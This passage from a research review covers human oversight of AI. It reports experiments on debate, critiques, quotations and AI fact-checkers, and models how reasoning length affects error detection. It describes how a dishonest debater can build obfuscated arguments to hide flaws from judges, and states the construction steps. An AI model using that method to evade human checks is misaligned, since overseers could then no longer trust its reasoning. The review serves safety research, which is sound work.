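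Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow the model's errors, but also less likely to benefit when it was right. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The argument for it cited Wikipedia, but so did the argument that correctly put him fifth. A reader who sees only the arguments has little reason to prefer either, and some chose the wrong one. Palod and colleagues later showed two-sided arguments to high-school graduates and found no clear effect on the miss rate.

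### Debate before a judge

In a debate, each side can answer the other. Researchers who propose debate as a way to supervise AI hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still find the truth. Most debate experiments with human judges have used QuALITY, the collection of long stories and questions that Wen and colleagues used in their RLHF experiment. The judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. Choosing the incorrect one also means rejecting the correct one, so misses and false alarms can't be counted separately.

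Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired writers to argue for each answer and support it with quotations, then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question, with the whole story available. Workers were more accurate with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

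One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other. The team therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The team also chose the best 16 of 32 judges, allowed them up to five minutes per judgement and let them decline to answer.

| Final judgement | Right | Wrong | Declined |
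|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, more reward for declining | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals, more reward for declining | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either payment scheme. Changing the payments reduced wrong answers more than the arguments did, because judges declined to answer more often, but it also reduced right answers.

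*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with a different design. The judges couldn't read the story and saw only the parts the debaters quoted. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Judges could question them and decide when to end the debate. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

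Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with one adviser. The researchers added the single-adviser sessions and GPT-4 partway through the project, and the participants changed over time, so the comparisons are not fully controlled.

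Misses and false alarms can be separated in sessions with a single adviser. Judges accepted 40% of wrong advice from people and, given their 74% overall accuracy, must have rejected roughly 12% of right advice. With GPT-4, they accepted only 13% of wrong advice but rejected 26% of right advice. The 2023 model was poor at defending falsehoods, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be honest, so judges might accept more wrong advice from models that argue better.

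*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger advocates than the earlier experiment. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen arguments and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. The 21 judges were selected from 30 people for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. As before, they could not read the story, but a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

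| Help | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| One adviser, wrong half of the time | 78% | 22% |
| Debate | 88% | 12% |

The figure for judges without help comes from a separate experiment with different questions, so the exact gap between judges with and without help is uncertain. The comparison between one adviser and debate is more reliable. Letting judges question the debaters did not raise accuracy.

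Khan and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the wrong verdicts with one adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage. A judge with only one adviser can't tell whether the adviser is withholding evidence against the answer or there is none, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to produce that evidence.

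Judges' confidence gave some warning of errors, but confident judges were still sometimes wrong. In debates where the judges did not question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those. But Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate between people were right only 88% of the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single adviser. Judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed claims about the disease in 448 sessions of each kind. Debate led to more accurate verdicts, mainly among judges with mainstream views. When those judges started out wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with debate.

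### Quotations or arguments

The experiments compared debate with different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Parrish and colleagues gave both groups the quotations and varied only the arguments. Khan and colleagues compared debate with giving judges no information at all, or with a single adviser who could withhold evidence. Debate can help judges by showing them more evidence, even if the arguments themselves persuade them of the truth no more often than of the falsehood.

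Two other findings support this explanation. In a survey during the later project, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without genuine quotations, the dishonest side could invent a version of the story.

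Wikipedia passages also helped people check claims without making them defer to the model's errors, and the interactive layouts that helped students check arithmetic showed the problem's quantities rather than a verdict. Much reasoning, though, has no text to quote. A debater can settle a dispute about what a character said by quoting the line, but a disputed step in a proof may require another argument.

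### Critiques of critiques

If judging a long solution is too hard, judging a critique of it may be easier, and judging a critique of that critique easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. (This is not the Wen who led the RLHF experiment.) At the first level, a person answers a question. At the second, another person reads two such answers and gives their own. At the third, someone reads the two answers and two critiques of them before answering.

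When people wrote all the material, accuracy rose with each level, for example from 66% to 83% to 91% on school mathematics. But a person at the third level benefits from the work of four others, so a majority vote might have been as accurate. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared each result with a majority vote that required about the same total effort.

| Exam | One person answering | Majority vote among critics | Person judging critiques |
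|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each exam had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points. Judging critiques beat the vote by less than three questions even in mathematics, and did not beat it in Chinese reading. The experiment gives good evidence that seeing other people's work helps, but little evidence that another level of criticism helps more than another opinion.

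The researchers then replaced the written material with answers and critiques by Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone scored 44%. Those who saw two answers from the larger model scored 69%, and those who also saw its critiques scored 70%. The model scored 62% and 64% on the same two tasks. Across two exams and two sizes of model, people did better than the model in six of eight comparisons. Most of the differences were only a few questions, so the results only suggest that people added something. A further level of critique lowered human accuracy in three of the four settings.

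These scores record whether people chose the right answer, so they don't show how often people missed an error in a critique. They also provide little evidence about misleading help. Wen, Lou and colleagues removed every question that the model always got wrong, because such questions would produce uniform answers. On those questions, all the answers and critiques could mislead the reader in the same direction. When the researchers gave two models a pair of wrong answers to judge, the models recovered the right answer only 1% and 14% of the time, but nobody ran that test on people.

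### Giving people the cases the model is unsure about

The experiments so far gave people every case, including many that the model could handle better alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) instead divided the work between people and AI. They compared paid raters, an AI fact-checker that searches the web, and combinations of the two. Each method checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model.

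The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single rater and 80.6% for a majority vote among several. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority.

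Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Accuracy rose 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, but they made up only 14.6% of the total. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, each with different raters. The only kind that raised accuracy significantly was search results with selected quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict.

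| Help | Rater accuracy, model right | Rater accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help (chart only) |

Raters given only quotations were right 73.3% of the time overall. The paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, although the two figures in the table imply about 67%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped most when the model was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it produced no reliable overall gain. A version of debate, with one complete argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt, and the raters may have ignored it.

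In a larger round with several ratings per sentence, combining the model's confident verdicts with a vote among raters who saw quotations reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for raters without help. Practice probably accounts for part of the improvement, because the same pool of raters supplied both rounds and had gained experience in between. On the difficult sentences, the vote's accuracy rose by 13 points from one round to the other, whereas quotations had raised individual accuracy by only 4 to 6 points when the researchers tested raters with and without them at the same time.

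The final round suggests that help that benefits novices can hold back raters who have learned the task. By then, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped raters, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence cut the odds of a correct rating on the difficult sentences by about 27%. Combining the model's confident verdicts with the practised raters' unaided ones raised accuracy to 90.3%.

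### When a person improves on the model

The next table collects the numbers. Unless noted otherwise, each arrow points from judgements made without help to judgements made with it. Most of the studies report only total errors, which combine misses and false alarms.

| Study and kind of help | Misses | False alarms | Person with help against model alone | When the help was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
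| Saunders and colleagues, critiques of misleading summaries | 73% → 55% | Invalid complaints per summary: about 0.23 → 0.39 | Not tested | Not reported separately |
| Si and colleagues, explanations | All errors: 41% → 26% | Not separated | 74% against 78% | Accuracy 49% → 35% |
| Parrish and colleagues, arguments and rebuttals added to quotations | Wrong choices: 17.5% → 20.7% | Same figure | No model involved | One side was always wrong |
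| Michael and colleagues, one human adviser → human debate | Wrong choices: 26% → 16% | Same figure | Not tested | Judges accepted 40% of a lone adviser's wrong advice |
| Khan and colleagues, debate between models | Wrong choices: 40% → 12% | Same figure | 88% against 76% for a model judging debates | Lone wrong advisers often misled judges (chart only) |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, critiques by the larger model, mathematics | All errors: 56% → 30% | Not separated | 70% against 64% | Not tested on people |
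| Jain and colleagues, quotations, difficult sentences only | All errors: 31–33% → 27% | Not separated | 73% against 61% | Accuracy 61.5% → 64.0%, not significant |

Whether people judge better than a model depends partly on what text the model is given. In the debate experiment, human judges, who had only the debates, did better than a model given the same debates but worse than a model given the full story, which scored 92.5%.

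It also depends on how often the model is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a person who overrules a wrong verdict corrects it, and one who overrules a right verdict spoils it. Let q be the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, D the share of wrong verdicts that the person overrules, and F the share of right verdicts that the person overrules. The person improves on the model only if corrections outnumber spoiled verdicts:

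q × D > (1 − q) × F, which is the same as q > F ÷ (D + F)

| Help | D | F | The person improves accuracy if the model is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with verdict (Si and colleagues) | 35% | 13% | 27% of the time |
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | 54% | 21% | 28% of the time |
| Advice from GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% | 23% of the time |
| Quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 64% | 21% | 24% of the time |

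The people who saw only passages or quotations did not know the model's verdict, so "overruling" it here means reaching a different one. In all four cases, people's verdicts are more accurate than the model's only if the model is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than the model. The AI fact-checker was wrong on 40% of the sentences it was unsure about, so people did better than it on those. If raters had overruled it at the same rates on all 1,918 sentences, where it was wrong 12% of the time, they would have made the results worse.

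A model that is wrong 5% of the time would make 50 errors in 1,000 answers. At the rates measured with explanations, people would correct about 18 of those errors and change about 124 right answers to wrong ones. Both rates might change if errors were that rare. The outcome is better if an objection only sends the answer to someone else to check. The 18 errors are still caught, and a false alarm takes up time instead of turning a right answer into a wrong one.

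## How the length of the reasoning affects detection

A critique or a debate helps partly because it tells evaluators where to look. Without one, they have to search the whole reasoning chain, and reasoning models write long ones. *When the Chain Breaks* annotated 13 such chains, averaging 156 sentences each, while the students who checked school arithmetic read four to seven steps. No published experiment seems to have put comparable errors into short and long chains and counted how many of them people missed, so the effect of length has to be inferred from looser comparisons and simple models of reading.

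### Comparisons that come close

In most of the existing data, the effect of length is hard to isolate because longer solutions also differ in other ways. The ProcessBench annotators agreed less often on longer solutions, but those solutions answered harder problems. OpenAI's contractors became less accurate as training lengthened a model's solutions, but the training also made the solutions hard to understand. Zhou and colleagues kept all their solutions to a similar length so that difficulty would not differ between layouts.

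Palod and colleagues came closest to comparing a long text with a short one. The high-school graduates in their study accepted about as many wrong answers with DeepSeek R1's full trace (54%) as with a summary of it (51%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 points fewer wrong answers accepted with the trace to 17 points more, so the result doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

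The participants may not have read the full traces. The researchers expected the eight problems to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes each, which is enough to read 600 words at an ordinary pace. R1's traces for hard exam problems are often far longer. Participants who called a full trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who called it unhelpful, but they were less accurate (56% against 67%).

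The comparison matters in practice because many people never see the full text. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all showed only summaries in their interfaces as of March 2026. Summaries may also look more complete than they are. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps. The median rating was 3.33 for R1's full traces and 4.54 for summaries of them. Summaries leave out steps by design, so readers were probably rating how smoothly the text read.

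One experiment varied length directly, though it used short explanations instead of chains of steps. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people saw answers that OpenAI and Google models of the time had given to exam and trivia questions. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". Participants then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

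Longer explanations made people more confident. The data were 25 times as likely if explanation length affected confidence as if it did not. But people became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one got the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra confidence in right and wrong answers alike would make people miss more wrong answers and raise fewer false alarms.

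Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about reasoning chains. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so even a good explanation might not have helped them. Steyvers and colleagues also assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording without regard to whether the answer was right. Participants relied on that wording, which probably pushed all the scores towards chance. With the models' ordinary explanations, the scores were 59% to 60%.

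### A reading-time model

A simple model shows what length could do when time is limited. A reader needs s seconds to check a step and has T seconds for a chain of n steps, one of which is wrong. If the reader reaches the wrong step, the probability of catching the error is d. Then:

miss rate = 1 − d × min(1, T ÷ (n × s))

The last factor is the share of the steps that the reader has time to check. For illustration, s is 12 seconds and d is 0.66, both from the students who read school arithmetic as plain text. T is three minutes, the limit in one of the rating studies, and the longest chain has 97 steps, like a trace used to test the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*.

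| Steps | Time for a full check | Miss rate with three minutes | Miss rate with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 minutes | 34% | 34% |
| 15 | 3 minutes | 34% | 34% |
| 30 | 6 minutes | 67% | 34% |
| 97 | 19.4 minutes | 90% | 34% |

In three minutes, the reader checks 15 of the 97 steps and misses the error about nine times in ten. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and several of the assumptions behind them are doubtful.

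Each "step" in the 97-step trace is a single sentence, and many sentences only state a plan or express doubt. In the 13 annotated traces, 58% of sentences made a checkable claim. If the same share holds for the 97 steps, about 56 need checking, and the miss rate falls to 82%. The 12 seconds also include reading the problem and entering a verdict, so checking a step takes less than that.

Readers may also skim all 97 steps instead of stopping at step 15. Suppose the chance of missing an error falls by a constant factor with each second spent on a step, and is 34% after 12 seconds. Spreading three minutes evenly over the steps then gives a miss rate of 0.34^0.155, or 85%. This is slightly better than reading 15 steps properly, but the estimate is optimistic because a reader at an ordinary pace would see only seven words of each step.

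A long trace can contain more than one error, which helps a reader who only has to say whether something is wrong. If a reader has an 89.8% chance of missing any one error in three minutes, the chance of missing all of five unrelated errors scattered at random is 0.898⁵, or 58%. The additional errors do not help much with finding the first one.

The model assumes that d stays the same in a long chain, and this is the assumption most likely to make it overestimate detection. *When the Chain Breaks* discusses a trace in which an AI answers a question about the 1977 New York Yankees. The AI first gave a player's statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later restated them as fact without any new evidence. Nothing in or near the later sentence signals a problem, so a reader has to remember or find the hedge many sentences earlier. Checking four to seven steps of arithmetic doesn't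 require this.

### False alarms add up

Giving readers more time solves only part of the problem, because each additional step is another chance to flag a sound step by mistake. If a reader wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, the share of sound n-step chains that get at least one flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 2%, the reader wrongly flags at least one step in 11% of sound six-step chains and 86% of sound 97-step chains.

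The 2% is also an illustrative figure, but it is realistic for careful readers. One specialist checked legal arguments sentence by sentence and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the sound sentences. Another did the same with Lojban arguments and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Over 97 steps, those rates would produce at least one false alarm in 97% and 69% of sound chains, respectively.

A yes-or-no verdict then carries little information. With unlimited time, the reader in the example would flag 95% of the 97-step chains that contain one error, but would also flag 86% of the sound chains. Many of the flags on the flawed chains would fall on the wrong step.

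A reader could limit false alarms by objecting only when very sure. To bring false alarms on 97-step chains back down to 11%, the reader would have to wrongly flag no more than about one sound step in 800. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, that stricter threshold would cut the chance of catching an error at the step where it occurs from 66% to 29%. Longer chains can therefore raise the miss rate to 71% even when readers have no time limit.

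In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. The automatic error detector in *When the Chain Breaks* found 80% of the wrong sentences in the annotated traces, but on average only 31% of its flags were correct. Of its false alarms, 44% came from misjudging an early step and then flagging later steps that relied on it. People who misunderstand a premise may do the same. When false alarms cluster, fewer chains contain one than if the same number were spread evenly, so the 86% is probably too high for a reader with an average rate of 2%. People can also return to a step and withdraw an objection.

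Detection is also harder to score when a model corrects itself. The 97-step trace contains wrong values that the model later corrected. Whether flagging one of them counts as a detection or a false alarm depends on how the study defines an error. Such cases are more common in traces with longer exploration.

### Reading backwards from the answer

People start inspecting a trace in different places. In *When the Chain Breaks*, nine experienced users described their methods. One first considered whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors in repetitive passages. Several complained that the example was too long, or that they could not connect conclusions to premises once the model had revised earlier steps.

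Evaluators could save a lot of time by starting from the answer, if they know which steps support it. If only 15 of 97 steps do, three minutes is enough to check them all, and in the reading-time model the miss rate for errors that affect the answer returns to 34%.

*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool meant to supply that knowledge. ReasonDiag links each step to its premises and colours suspected errors red. One user, a mathematics undergraduate, started at the final answer of the 97-step trace and followed the red links back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit in the calculation.

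Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.0 for judging correctness. The researchers conclude that it helps more than plain text, but no participant worked from plain text alone, and the paper reports ratings, not how many errors participants found. It therefore gives no miss rate for long traces, with or without the tool. *ReTrace* (2025), which studied other ways to display such traces, asked participants whether the final answer was correct and logged their time. An experiment on length could use the same measures and vary the number of steps.

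Without drawn links, readers have to work out the dependencies themselves. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a version of this skill on 80 people with university degrees, using traces of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 solving school arithmetic problems. For each of 50 questions, participants read the trace up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences the target depended on. To determine the correct answer, the researchers had deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model generate the target sentence again. They counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if the new version had a clearly different meaning.

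Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. They took a median of 44 seconds per question, and those who took longer did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence about finding errors than it first appears. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but by the deletion test it depends on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence that gives the distance changes nothing because the distance is also in the problem, whereas deleting the filler changes what the model writes next. Someone checking the argument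 needs to know which statements justify the target sentence, and the sentence that gives the distance would be a sensible answer to that question.

Levy and colleagues show that readers can't reliably tell from the text how the model produced it. A person can follow the logic back from an answer and confirm that it holds together, yet be wrong about which parts of the reasoning influenced the answer. The experiment used only the first 20 or so sentences of reasoning on easy problems, so it doesn't show whether readers lose track of ordinary logical dependencies in longer texts.

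### Flaws that nobody can locate

If someone can always tell which half of an argument contains the mistake, length hardly matters, because asking "which half?" seven times is enough to find the flawed step among 97. Proposals for supervising AI by debate rely on a similar shortcut, in which the opposing debater points to the faulty part so that the judge need not read a huge argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges. In structured debates on physics questions, each side broke its answer into smaller claims, and the debate then moved into one of them. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

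Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime, though nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of the claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeating the question with new values of X. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime.

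The physics arguments worried them more, since they looked like ordinary honest ones. A debater can construct one as follows:

1. Choose a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it is substantial enough to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
3. Assert it, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat.

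After enough rounds, the dishonest debater has probably made several false claims without knowing which ones are false. Questioning it therefore won't show that it is hiding a known error, and the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. The honest physics arguments in the experiments had around 30 claims, with less than half of the structure written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Few people can reliably tell 96% confidence from 99%, but small doubts compound over a long argument. If 30 independent claims must all hold, 99% confidence in each gives the argument a 74% chance of being sound, while 96% confidence in each gives only 29%.

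The reading-time model describes the judge's position well. Checking 15 randomly chosen steps out of 1,000 finds a single flaw at most 1.5% of the time, and nobody can point the judge to a more likely step. But the experiments provide no miss rate, and Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The arguments were also designed to hide the flaws. An accidental error in a model's long reasoning may be much easier to locate, as the failed subtraction was.

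Requiring shorter arguments would not remove the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation short enough for an AI to carry out can become far too long to write down once every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano similarly note that experts can often be justifiably confident because of long experience that they could not turn into a step-by-step argument for a layperson.

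### Replies to the problem of length

The main theoretical reply doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. If one of 100 claims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a 1% chance of being false. No single claim looks suspicious, but if the doubts are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. The debater who built the argument can't show that the doubt about any particular claim is misplaced, because it can't locate the flaw any better than the estimator can.

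An honest argument that needs all 100 claims to be true could attract the same doubts. It is easier to defend if its conclusion still holds despite a few small mistakes, or if the honest debater can show that particular doubts are too high. The proposal is a mathematical analysis of idealised debaters, so it does not show how well people would judge such estimates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary way debate training could fail to produce the intended results. It is optimistic about the new method but still asks for a proof that whatever method developers use will work.

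A more direct way to deal with long reasoning is to give each step to a different reader. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with short structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each evaluator judged one part of an argument with little of the surrounding context. When evaluators judged only the main claim, without supporting arguments, they did no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones. They did better than chance when they could assess one or two layers of supporting claims.

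Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and acknowledges limitations in the method. The experiment shows that separate judgements can be combined into a useful verdict, but because the arguments were short, it does not show that the approach works for a hundred steps. Adding layers also creates more opportunities for false alarms.

The figures from earlier in this section can show what dividing the work might achieve on a 97-step trace. The last row assumes that three people independently check every step and that a step counts as flagged only if at least two of them flag it.

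| Arrangement | Total reading time | Error not flagged | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, three minutes | 3 minutes | 90% | 26% |
| One reader, no limit | 19 minutes | 34% | 86% |
| One stricter reader, no limit | 19 minutes | 71% | 11% |
| Three readers per step, two must agree | 58 minutes | 27% | 11% |

On these assumptions, three readers per step would miss fewer errors on the long trace than one student missed on a short solution, and would raise no more false alarms. This would take almost an hour of work. The readers would do worse if they tended to miss the same errors, or if they saw a step without the earlier statements it relies on.

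Barnes and Christiano note that a debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. In that case, the debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgement can look for flaws. Neither a debate nor an automatic checker helps when the judge or checker cannot assess the faulty step itself. For example, no number of readers could verify the claim "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X".
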